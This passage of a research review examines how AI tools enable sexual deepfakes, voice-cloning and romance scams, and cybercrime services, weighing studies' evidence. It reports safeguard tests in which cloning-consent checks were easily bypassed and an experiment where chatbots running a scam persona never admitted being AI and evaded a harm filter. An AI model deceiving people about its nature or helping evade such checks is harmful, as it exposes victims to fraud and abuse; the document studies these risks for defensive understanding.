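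To find requests, the researchers gave a language model the text of each post and told it whether any attached picture was sexual. The model flagged 16,876 posts as requests and was correct on 95 per cent of a sample of 200. Face-recognition software then searched the same thread for a sexual deepfake of the requested person, and found one for 3,814 requests, or 22.6 per cent. The true share of requests fulfilled could be higher, because the software misses hidden faces and the search doesn't cover pictures that producers deliver privately. It could also be lower, because a picture made for one requester would count as an answer to anyone else in the thread who had asked for the same person.

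Even if the true response rate were twice as high, most requests would go unanswered, whereas a nudify tool responds to almost everyone. Producers again limit how many requests are met. On MrDeepFakes, 95 per cent of paid requests received a reply because sellers were competing for customers. Most of the work on 4chan is free, so producers can pick the targets they like and requesters have to compete for their attention.

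### How producers use that choice

Over 90 per cent of posts on the board are anonymous, so Cui and colleagues could follow only producers who used a name. They found 61 who had each posted at least five items. Together, these producers posted 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total. The most prolific posted 780, about 19 a day. Hugh Nelson was paid for at most 500 images over a year and a half. One person with current software can therefore serve far more requesters than Nelson could, though still far fewer than a website.

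Visible producers seem to attract requests. Named producers opened all five of the threads that drew the most requests, and total requests on the board peaked when the most prolific producer opened new threads. Cui and colleagues conclude that this producer's activity drove the peaks, which is plausible because people are more likely to ask when they can see someone answering. But the evidence is the timing of one person's threads over six weeks, and that person may have opened them when the board was already busy.

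Six of the ten most active producers also set rules for requesters. One accepted only Asian targets and excluded celebrities and Instagram figures. Another preferred young women and said he was more likely to fill requests that included the target's name and the requester's relationship to her. These producers sought out private individuals, whom MrDeepFakes at least claimed to protect. Asking for names can also put a target's name beside her picture in a public thread, where classmates or colleagues could find it. A nudify tool needs only the photo, so in this respect a human producer can do more damage than the software.

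Seventeen of the 61 gave practical advice on equipment or technique. Cui and colleagues argue that this advice creates new producers who can carry on if the established ones leave. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not trace anyone from asking for advice to making images.

### Why producers work for free

Some producers advertise on the board. They put Discord or Telegram contact details in their usernames or posts and offer private commissions, usually for money. Others seem to want recognition, and the board's users call producers "wizards".

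For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. The researchers recruited mainly through an online community that bans sexual images of real people without consent, and most participants described making fictional characters or erotic stories. Their reasons included sexual interest, creative expression, money, friendship and the technical challenge. A moderator said that some members of a large community join to learn, knowing nothing about AI.

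Three of the 28 disclosed that they had also made sexual images of real people without consent. Their motives were sexual gratification, boredom, status in a community and payment. One said that making images in general was "less about satisfying myself" than about getting the most realistic result, and enjoyed making things others had found difficult. Some said they had done no harm, and others presented what they did as security work.

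Three people are too few to show which motive is most common, and people who have committed abuse have reason to make their motives sound better. One of the three withdrew the admission as soon as the interviewer asked about personal boundaries. Still, the interviews fit what happens on 4chan, where producers make thousands of items without charging. Cutting off payments would hurt a nudify site much more than a producer who works for status.

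### Have private individuals replaced celebrities?

Cui and colleagues claim that people who are not celebrities now make up 55.8 per cent of targets, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research, but they do not say which study the lower figure comes from. Earlier studies mostly covered places that favoured celebrities. MrDeepFakes, which Han and colleagues studied, officially allowed only celebrity targets, though it enforced the rule loosely. Research on downloadable models looked largely at files that their makers had labelled as celebrities.

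The classifier adds further uncertainty. Cui and colleagues used a Google language model to recognise faces, with a second step to check each answer, and the results matched the hand labels for 88 of 100 images. If all the errors ran in the same direction, the true share of private individuals could be as low as about 44 per cent or as high as about 68 per cent. The researchers instructed the model to name a celebrity only when it was very confident, so it may have classed some lesser-known influencers as private individuals. It would also have counted any invented people in wholly AI-made images as private individuals. But the researchers treated anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, a much lower threshold than MrDeepFakes used, and this reduces the private share.

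Private targets were also common on this board before 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 2024 and 2025 and found that 86.1 per cent asked for synthetic sexual images. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, and requesters often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. People had made such requests there when producers still used Photoshop. Cui and colleagues argue that earlier research overlooked private targets because their pictures rarely leave the thread where they first appear. If so, part of the apparent rise comes from researchers now looking at the threads themselves.

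The requests are better evidence of whom people want to target than the pictures are:

| What Cui and colleagues counted | Number | Celebrities | Private individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 16,876 | 25% | 75% |
| Requests with a matching deepfake | 3,814 | 28% | 72% |
| All sexual deepfakes posted | 24,105 | 44% | 56% |

Requesters mostly want people who are not famous, and celebrities are far more common among the pictures than among the requests. There are more than six pictures for every matched request, so producers probably post many that nobody asked for, and they seem to choose celebrities more often when they do.

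Tools that work from a single photo have made such requests much easier to fulfil. Private individuals therefore probably make up a larger share of completed deepfakes than before, but the jump from 4.7 to 55.8 per cent does not measure that change. Running the same classifier on older archives of the board would give a fairer comparison.

### Reusable faces on Civitai

Some producers now make small add-on files, usually called LoRAs, instead of individual pictures. These files adapt a freely downloadable image model to reproduce a particular face, body or style. Anyone who downloads one can make as many pictures as they like, so the producer's working hours no longer limit how many people the work can serve.

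In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used Civitai's public data feed to find every model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total, or about 430 each on average. Four in five were add-on files. The researchers also labelled by hand a smaller set of popular models from Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96 per cent of those depicting real people depicted women. They did not run any of the models.

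These figures do not measure how many sexual deepfakes people made. Someone might download a file and never use it, or use it for hundreds of pictures, sexual or not. About 15 per cent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and fewer than 1 per cent had tags such as "nude". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to avoid explicit labels. The "Celebrity" tag was also loose, and at least one model tagged this way depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

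Production was concentrated, as on 4chan. The models came from 2,804 accounts. One had uploaded 975 models, while almost half had uploaded only one. Users could tip makers in the site's virtual currency, but the celebrity models had earned only about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents per model. Some makers may have earned money elsewhere, but tips alone cannot explain why they did so much work.

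Civitai also let users post bounties, which offered money for things they could not find or make, and other users competed for the reward. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) used an automated browser to copy 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. A language model searched them for requests concerning real people, and a researcher checked the results and confirmed 323, 289 of which concerned women.

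Only 24 of the 323 bounties came with explicit example images or wording, according to the site's own ratings and the researchers' labels. That is probably an undercount. The language model refused to process the most explicit images, so it saw only the titles and descriptions of bounties that Civitai rated as adult, and would have missed real people who appeared only in the pictures. Also, 62 per cent of all bounties asked for an add-on file. A requester could post harmless photos of an actress, receive a file that reproduces her face, and make sexual images privately. Other requesters presumably wanted only what they described.

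Bounties paid an average of $6.00 for adult content and $5.30 for the rest, though comments suggest that some requesters paid more outside the system. Requesters awarded the money in 84 per cent of cases, compared with the 23 per cent of requests answered on 4chan. However, most bounties did not involve a real person, and the study does not give a separate rate for those that did.

Rules did little to stop the requests at first. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but they continued to appear. Ten of the 24 explicit bounties lacked the site's notice that only "work-safe" images of real people were allowed. When other users questioned the ethics of one request, the requester replied that the pictures showed his wife, which nobody on the site could check and she had no way to confirm.

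In May 2025 Civitai extended its ban on depicting real people to the whole platform, but many of the files had already spread. Cui and colleagues found links on 4chan to 1,451 models that their publishers described as adult, almost all on a single archive that copies files from other sites. Hosts had deleted 63 per cent of the archived models at least once, yet people could still download them.

### What Fiverr sellers offer

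Fiverr bans sexual content and deepfakes. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* (February 2026), Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman looked for sellers who offered them anyway. In November 2025 they searched the site's public pages for likely terms and followed links to related listings, which produced 810 candidates. A language model classified 593 of these as AI sexual services based on their text. A researcher checked 200 listings and found that the model had wrongly flagged none but had missed more than a quarter of the sexual ones, often because only the pictures showed what was on offer.

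Dawoud and colleagues found that 82.8 per cent of the 593 listings had features that could enable deepfakes, such as face swaps or custom models, but this is not the share of sellers who make sexual images of real people on request. Just over half of the listings mention OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, and many offer to create an invented "AI influencer" for the customer to run as a business. Only 1.4 per cent, about eight listings, explicitly mention customer-supplied photos. Another 20.7 per cent offer to train a custom model, which might depict an invented person, the customer or someone who has not consented. The researchers did not contact sellers or buy anything, so they could not see what sellers would accept in a private message.

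Three-quarters of these sellers had joined Fiverr in 2025, compared with 28 per cent of sellers in the site's ordinary AI categories. Arrivals jumped in July, August and November, and Dawoud and colleagues suggest that the closure of MrDeepFakes in May may explain this. The two-month delay makes that doubtful, and better image models and the fashion for AI influencers could explain the rise equally well. Supply seems to exceed demand, since fewer than half of the listings had made a sale.

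Fiverr is therefore good evidence that skilled people still sell custom AI sexual content on an ordinary marketplace, and weak evidence about abuse.

### Why requesters don't just use a tool

The best-supported explanation is that people want custom work. A nudify tool turns one photo into one picture or a short clip, usually from a fixed menu. Many Civitai bounties asked for something reusable, and a fifth of the sexual listings on Fiverr offered to train a model. Someone who wants the same person in many scenes, or a particular style, needs either skill or a producer. Four of the people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed took commissions for custom images. But demand for custom work cannot explain most of the traffic on 4chan, where many requesters just attach a photo and ask for the clothes to be removed. One producer there offered a choice of three video scenes, much like the menu on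 a nudify website.

Some people may turn to producers for video. It made up a third of the items on 4chan, and 60 per cent of the videos showed private individuals, compared with 53 per cent of the images. Cui and colleagues estimate that with one family of models, generating a clip costs about 17 times as much as generating an image. A clip that a producer gives away is therefore worth something, but not much, because nudify services on Telegram sell clips from around $1.

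For people who ask on 4chan, avoiding the payment process could matter more than saving money, since they need no account, card or cryptocurrency and leave no billing record. However, several nudify sites now offer the first picture free, and no study has asked requesters whether having to pay deterred them.

Refusals by mainstream tools clearly affect people who make sexual content. Some people Mink and colleagues interviewed began looking for other tools after a chatbot refused them. Fiverr's sexual listings mention Stable Diffusion, which people can run on their own computers, about six times as often as Midjourney, a commercial service that forbids such content. But refusals don't explain ordinary nudify requests well, since none of the ten dedicated sites that Mantzarlis tested rejected the image because of its content. If the British and European bans close many of those sites, some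 of their users may turn to producers.

Some requesters on 4chan seem to want more than a picture. People kept posting even though more than three-quarters of requests had no visible answer and other users shared links to nudify sites in the same threads. Some may enjoy showing a target to an audience, being chosen by a well-known producer or having strangers comment on her. Users also egged one another on when they made public requests to Grok on X, which fits this explanation. But a request is free and takes a minute, so a one-in-five chance of an answer may be enough. The same person may also be using a nudify tool while they wait.

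None of these studies interviewed people who only make requests. Mink and colleagues spoke mainly to makers, and the others worked from posts and listings. Old 4chan posts could still help to tell the explanations apart. For about two weeks from the end of December 2025, Grok undressed people on X for free, in public and with few refusals. If requests on 4chan fell during those weeks and recovered after X imposed its limits, many requesters wanted the picture and would take it from whoever supplied it fastest. If requests held steady, the producers and their audience were probably part of the attraction. Cui and colleagues began collecting data on 27 January, almost two weeks after the last of those limits, so their data cannot show which happened.

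## Voice cloning and automated conversation in scams

Volkert and Ajder surveyed the trade in fakes in 2020 and found that fraudsters were buying few of any kind. Voice cloning now costs as little as $5 a month, and language models write fluent messages in most major languages. But scammers could already impersonate relatives and write persuasive messages, so it is unclear how much the new tools add.

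### From mimics to clones

In a family-emergency scam, also called a grandparent scam, a caller claims that a relative has crashed a car or landed in jail and needs money at once. Scammers used to try to roughly imitate the relative's voice, according to *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products. Tears, panic and a bad line hid the differences. One caller told a woman in New York that he was her grandson and had broken his nose, which would explain an odd voice.

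Without cloning software, private people are harder to imitate than celebrities. An impressionist can study a politician for hours, but a scammer has probably never heard the target's grandson speak. The software largely removes this difference, much as tools that need only one photo did for images.

To imitate a victim's relative, a scammer now needs a short recording of that person, perhaps from a social media video, and an account with a cloning service. Speechify asks for a clip of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared for American regulators. The user then types text and receives a recording of the cloned voice reading it. The cheapest Speechify plan with cloning costs $19 a month, billed as $228 a year in advance. One grandmother wrote to Consumer Reports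 that a scammer had demanded $5,000 from her.

Newer software changes a scammer's voice into another person's as the scammer talks to the victim. This lets the scammer answer unexpected questions, which they could not do with recorded clips.

### Six products and their safeguards

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of six free or cheap cloning products. The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available recordings and succeeded easily with four products: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four required users only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Consumer Reports concluded that the four companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

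The other two companies, Resemble AI and Descript, asked for a recording of the speaker. NBC Miami reported that the researchers easily got past Resemble AI's check, and that only Descript, which required a specific statement of consent, had a somewhat effective safeguard. But Descript was one of four companies that let people open an account with just a name, an email address or both.

At least one of the weaker products has since changed slightly. When the Consumer Federation of America examined Speechify in 2026, the service asked users to record a set script as well as tick a box. The federation found that Speechify did not check whether the recording matched the script, and that users could avoid the recording request altogether. Its testers also had cloned voices read the texts of known scams, and no filter stopped them. The federation is campaigning for action against the company,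 but its description of the ticked box matches the earlier test.

Consumer Reports recommended several further safeguards that would help against different scams. Blocking clones of famous people does not stop a scammer from cloning the voice of someone's grandson. Requiring the speaker's recorded consent would help protect him, and requiring a payment card on file would give police someone to trace. Neither requirement would burden most honest customers, since a narrator or film dubber can ask the speaker to record one sentence. A watermark, a hidden signal that marks audio as synthetic, helps only if someone checks for it, which a person on the telephone cannot do.

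### What listeners can hear

In most studies, people correctly classify 60 to 80 per cent of voices as real or cloned, according to the survey of earlier work in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Some of those studies used older or weaker software, and people do worse with current commercial clones.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs' instant service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each person. In one experiment, listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without knowing that some voices were synthetic. In the other, a separate group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated.

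In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues gave listeners in Britain a similar choice between human and AI-generated voices. They cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech and removed breaths and background noise from every clip. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested the openings of scam calls, but with ordinary synthetic voices rather than clones of real people.

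| Experiment | Listeners | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, identity | 304 | Is a clone the same person as a real recording? | The median listener said yes 83% of the time |
| Barrington and colleagues, real or AI | 300 | Judge single clips, half of them clones | Right about 61% of clones and 67% of real voices |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | Human or AI-generated? | Judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices human |
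| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | Human or AI-generated? | Judged 70% of clones and 72% of real voices human |
| *Can You Tell It's AI?* | 22 | Judge 10–15 second openings of scam calls | Below chance |

In the first of Lavan and colleagues' two tests, listeners correctly classified 62 per cent of the real voices and 42 per cent of the clones, an average of 52 per cent, which is little better than guessing.

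The identity experiment is closer to a real scam, because the victim is judging whether the caller is a particular person, not whether the voice is computer-generated. It also gives a rough idea of how much cloning adds. When Barrington and colleagues paired some speakers with a different real person whose voice was similar, the median listener took them for the same person 11 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a clone. The similar-sounding people were not trying to imitate anyone, so a good mimic would probably do better than 11 per cent, which would make a clone's true advantage smaller than this gap.

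None of these listeners knew the speakers, while a grandmother knows her grandson's voice. Familiarity may help less than expected. In one study, people who knew a university professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37 per cent of cases. Listeners told real voices from AI more accurately when clips were longer, and the clips in Barrington and colleagues' study averaged about five seconds. A long conversation might therefore expose a clone, so scammers have a reason to keep the "relative" on the line only briefly.

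### The fake Biden robocall

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call, about 40 seconds long, that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary election. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call and paid Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, $150 to make the audio. According to Barrington and colleagues, Carpenter used ElevenLabs, whose cloning plans started at $5 a month. Lingo Telecom carried the calls.

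Kramer requested the recording and Carpenter produced it, but producing it took no rare skill. Kramer could have made it himself for about a thirtieth of what he paid, or hired an impressionist, since Biden is among the most imitated people in America. If 20,000 voters got the call, the audio cost less than a cent per voter. Cloning made the deception cheaper and more convincing, but a 40-second imitation of a president was feasible before.

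The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million and Lingo Telecom $1 million. Kramer had ordered the message, and Lingo had delivered it. New Hampshire prosecutors also charged Kramer with two dozen crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Delivery was a better place to intervene than production because anybody could make the audio, but only a telephone company could put it through to thousands of homes.

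Not every cloning company protected politicians' voices after the case. In 2026, testers from the Consumer Federation of America used Speechify to clone Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone read the same message.

### The FBI's figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2 per cent) referred to AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3 per cent) of the losses.

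| Type of crime | AI-linked complaints | AI-linked losses | Share of all losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
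| All AI-linked complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster tricks a company into sending money, often by posing as a manager or supplier. The term also covers phone calls like one the Washington Post reported in 2019, in which the managing director of a British energy company thought he was speaking to his boss and the company lost $240,000.

Investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the AI-linked losses. The FBI describes scammers using AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to fake endorsements with the faces and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Cloned voices may well do more damage in these endorsements than in calls from supposed grandchildren. One person reportedly lost $690,000 after seeing a fake Elon Musk recommend an investment.

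By comparison, the FBI reports losses of just over $5 million from "distress" scams, its name for family-emergency calls. That is 0.6 per cent of the AI-linked losses and 0.02 per cent of all losses. The report does not make clear whether the $5 million covers every distress scam or only those that victims connected with AI. If it covers them all, losses to cloned voices are smaller still.

These numbers could be far too low. Many victims never report a fraud, and those who do may not know how the scammer made the voice. People aged 60 and over filed 20 per cent of all complaints but only 14 per cent of the AI-linked ones, perhaps because they are less likely to suspect AI. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise AI was involved, citing the gap between the $632 million of AI-linked investment losses and the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall. That is weak evidence,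 because the gap would be the same if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

Some errors inflate the count of AI scams. The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that contains a reference to AI, so a fake investment in an AI company would count even if nobody used AI to sell it. A victim fooled by a skilled human impersonator may also blame a cloned voice after reading about voice cloning in the news.

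Under-reporting affects every kind of fraud, so it changes the shares only if victims of cloned voices report less often than other victims or leave out the AI when they do report. For family-emergency scams to reach even 1 per cent of the recorded losses, their true losses would have to be about 40 times the recorded figure, with everything else unchanged. This is possible, but ordinary embarrassment would not be enough to explain it.

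The FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so its data also cannot reveal a trend yet. The Consumer Federation of America cites longer-running figures from the Federal Trade Commission, which put Americans' losses to impostor scams at $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. But that total includes text messages, emails and callers who used their own voices to impersonate officials, so it cannot show how much cloning contributed.

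### Where a family-emergency scam succeeds or fails

A scam call is a chain of tasks, and a cloned voice improves only part of it.

| Step | What the scammer needs | What a cloned voice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Someone with savings and a relative to impersonate | Adds work, because the scammer must also find a recording of the relative |
| Reaching the target | A working number and somebody who answers | Nothing |
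| Persuading | A familiar voice, a believable story and urgency | Makes the voice much more convincing |
| Collecting the money | A payment that no bank clerk or relative stops | Helps only if the victim's belief survives a warning |
| Moving the money | Accounts, couriers or cryptocurrency out of reach of the police | Nothing |

Consumer Reports asked its members in 2024 whether they had received such calls, and Brookman quotes seven of the replies. In most of them, the voice was convincing but something else revealed the scam. One grandfather was preparing to send money for a grandchild whose car had supposedly broken down on a trip when he realized that he would have heard from the grandchild's mother. A mother checked a location app and saw that her daughter was at home. The woman in New York noticed that "Mac" had called her "Gramma", whereas her grandson always adds her first name.

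Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, heard what sounded like his son crying on the phone about a crash that had injured a pregnant woman. The scammers used the son's voice only at the start, and then a man posing as the son's lawyer told him to wire money. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts that Schildhorn was about to pay when his real son called.

In one account, the voice, possibly a clone, did help with collecting the money. A grandmother went to her bank for $5,000 and did not believe the teller who told her it was a scam, because she was sure she had heard her grandson. These accounts cannot show how often scams fail, since most people who wrote in had found out in time. No one analysed the calls to confirm that the voices were synthetic.

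Collecting money from victims takes skills that a voice-cloning tool does not provide. A beginner who used one to persuade somebody to pay would still have to receive the money without being caught. Some scammers send couriers to collect cash or gold. The FBI received about 725 complaints about this in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, an average of $430,000 each. Most of the victims had fallen for scammers posing as technical support or officials.

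The extra work of choosing a target may explain why recorded losses from cloned family calls are small. Suppose a scammer without a clone makes 30 calls an hour and one in 200 succeeds. If finding a suitable family and a recording takes 20 minutes, the scammer can make only three cloned calls an hour. To earn as much, the scammer would need one in 20 to succeed, which is ten times the rate without a clone. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study accepted a clone about seven and a half times as often as a similar-sounding stranger, and that probably overstates the clone's advantage over a caller sobbing on a bad line. With these invented but not absurd numbers, a scammer earns more by calling more people without a clone. That would change if software also found the families and recordings.

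### Conversations run by language models

Software has already made the research behind one kind of scam, spear phishing, much cheaper. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over money or passwords, and spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient. Brookman cites work by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, who found that free AI services cut the cost of a tailored message from $4.60 to 12 cents. For $100, a scammer could send about 22 messages at the old price and over 800 at the new one. If one recipient in a hundred fell for the scam in either case, each victim would cost the scammer $460 at the old price and $12 at the new one. The lower cost lets each scammer make more attempts, even if AI writes no more persuasively than people do.

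Romance-baiting scams depend much more on persuasion. The scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether a language model could build the friendship.

Researchers told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week as part of a study of online relationships. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with delays and small typing errors added to make it seem human. Each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Both partners kept the conversation platonic, and on the seventh day each asked the volunteer to install a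 harmless app.

Ten of the 22 volunteers did what the program asked, and four did what the human asked. Volunteers rated the program higher for emotional trust and connection, and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. One called the conversation "almost addictive". Some briefly suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. One accepted the explanation that the partner was typing between work projects.

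Ten volunteers obeyed the program and four obeyed the human, a difference of six people. If those four were among the ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. If they were four different people, it would do so about 18 per cent of the time. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred one of them.

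The human baseline is a bigger limitation than the sample size. The staff chatted with volunteers as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas workers in scam operations have months of practice and often face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their human partners probably did worse than real scammers would. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, so the experiment skipped the stage at which most people ignore a stranger's message. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a website. The trial is good evidence that a language model can keep up a friendship for a week without being exposed, but only weak evidence that it would take more money than a professional scammer.

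Safeguards did little to stop the program. Gressel and colleagues gave its instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each, in five different ways, whether it was an AI. They repeated each question 20 times, and no model ever disclosed that it was. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Meta's filter for harmful messages caught 98 per cent of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands for payment. It missed nearly all the romance-baiting conversations because a message asking how someone's day went is not harmful, and it flagged the few it caught for the wrong reasons.

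Conversational AI can also be used against scammers. The British telephone company O2 has released Daisy, an AI voice meant to waste their time by keeping them talking.

### AI in scam compounds

Organised groups run many romance-baiting scams from guarded compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Traffickers lured or forced much of the workforce there. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, including 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. They mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87 per cent of the staff, or about 260, found targets and built trust by text. The rest took the victims' money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed the business.

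Low-level scam work needed little talent even before language models, because managers had in effect replaced skilled writers with scripts and training. One Malaysian survivor described scripts that workers copied and pasted, and long training in how to give a target "emotional value". Scammers could buy other parts of the business. An identity for registering a social media account cost $70 to $100, and one survivor had heard that a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200.

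AI has spread quickly in this setting. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish drafts, write replies based on the chat so far, and translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and French. Translation may do the most to change who becomes a victim, because a worker who speaks only Chinese can now befriend someone in Brazil. The sample is not representative, since the researchers found people through charities and survivor networks, but their unanimous answer is hard to dismiss in such a secretive business.

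Video calls used to be a weak point for scammers, because the person in the stolen photographs had to appear on screen. Scam compounds sometimes brought in a stand-in for a short call. Face-swapping software now lets another worker make the call. Gressel and colleagues class brief face-swapped "verification" calls as routine, meaning that at least three-quarters of the 34 insiders described AI-made faces or voices. Some groups employ their own software teams to build deepfake and translation tools. Outsiders can also obtain such tools, and Brookman cites press reports from April 2025 of criminals abroad swapping their faces live in romance scams.

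However, language models had not replaced the workers. Fewer than about a third of the insiders described experiments such as one worker running several AI-written conversations at once, and none reported a scam that was automated from start to finish. The main obstacle was price, because trafficked labour still cost the syndicates less than a language model. That comparison dates from 2025, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling.

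A syndicate that automated every friendly conversation would still depend on a few experienced people. Once a victim trusts the scammer, managers hand them to a senior specialist, who deals with their doubts and talks them into larger and larger payments. Insiders thought this work too important to leave to software. If language models brought in twice as many trusting victims, the syndicate could have too few specialists, unless it trained more or let software handle the smaller cases.

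Police pressure could speed up automation. Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to turn to software as governments raid compounds, because software needs no housing and cannot escape and testify. Automation would spare people from forced labour, but the fraud would continue. The syndicates would also depend more on AI companies, and they already worry about who can read their conversations. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear that the Chinese government was watching.

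## AI and the trade in cybercrime services

Scam syndicates, like many other online criminals, buy identities, copied websites and software from outside suppliers. Long before generative AI, someone with no technical skill could pay to have a website attacked or buy access to a computer that somebody else had hacked.

### Renting skill before generative AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how this market grew. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and broke into corporate and government networks. As more people came online, beginners gathered around them and used tools they barely understood. Some toolmakers began to sell their programs, which were hard to use, so customers also paid for help running them. Eventually producers found it more profitable to sell the tool and the labour together,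 an arrangement known as cybercrime as a service.

Specialists then divided up the work. Some break into computers and sell the access, while others rent out botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. A customer can combine these services without knowing how any of them works.

The market also had its own one-click products, such as "booters", paid services that knock a website or an online gamer's connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of security researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes booters as easy to access, cheap to use and difficult to stop. Police shut some down in 2018, but the effects were short-lived. They seized about 60 web domains in December 2022 and May 2023, and also set up fake booter sites and ran forum campaigns to deter customers.

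For an offender who can pay, AI may therefore add little to what the market already offers. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a lack of technical skill rarely holds a cybercrime business back. Much of the work is "boring", such as running servers, dealing with customers and cashing out the proceeds while police and platforms try to prevent it. A chatbot that writes code does little to help with these tasks.

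### Two scenarios for AI

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures, and treat them as the upper and lower limits of what AI might do to this market.

The upper-limit scenario is called the Stand-Alone Complex, after a science-fiction series. In it, someone packages the work of a whole criminal group into a largely autonomous system, a "crime-gang-in-a-box", that one person can run for income. Hired specialists would lose much of their place in the market, though some human work would remain because improvised systems break and defenders keep adapting. Competition between these systems for the same hijacked machines, payment channels and customers would also limit growth.

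The smallest change is "vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing what it should do in ordinary language. In this case, skilled people work somewhat faster and can look after more projects. Beginners can start more easily, but they produce a glut of poor tools that they don't understand and can't repair. The services on offer and the ways of making money stay much the same.

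Vibercrime would mainly raise participation. A Stand-Alone Complex could raise participation, attempts per person and the success rate all at once.

### What forum members did with AI

Hughes and colleagues tested which scenario was closer to reality by searching a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They looked for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

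Hughes and colleagues read 3,203 of these threads by hand: 300 drawn at random, 300 from across the topics that software had identified, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as discussions of AI coding. About 80 per cent of the model's choices were relevant, which suggests that it found AI coding in only about 2 per cent of all the threads. They warn that the model's selection alone would have been misleading, because it returned what they had asked for and missed more common uses of AI.

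Those common uses were mostly low-profit, high-volume schemes. Members generated blog posts to attract search traffic and advertising revenue, ran social media bots and wrote e-books to sell, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. Some used AI in romance scams. Most of these schemes had relied on automation before language models existed. AI also hurt some of them. Blog owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some scammers thought potential victims were talking to chatbots instead.

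AI coding help mostly benefited people who could already program. They used it in place of web searches and cheat sheets, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. One forum member pointed out that a beginner would not know which part of the code had broken or how to ask the chatbot to fix it. Beginners got more out of the ready-made scripts shared on the forums. Many also wanted the company and status of learning with other people, which a chatbot tutor does not provide.

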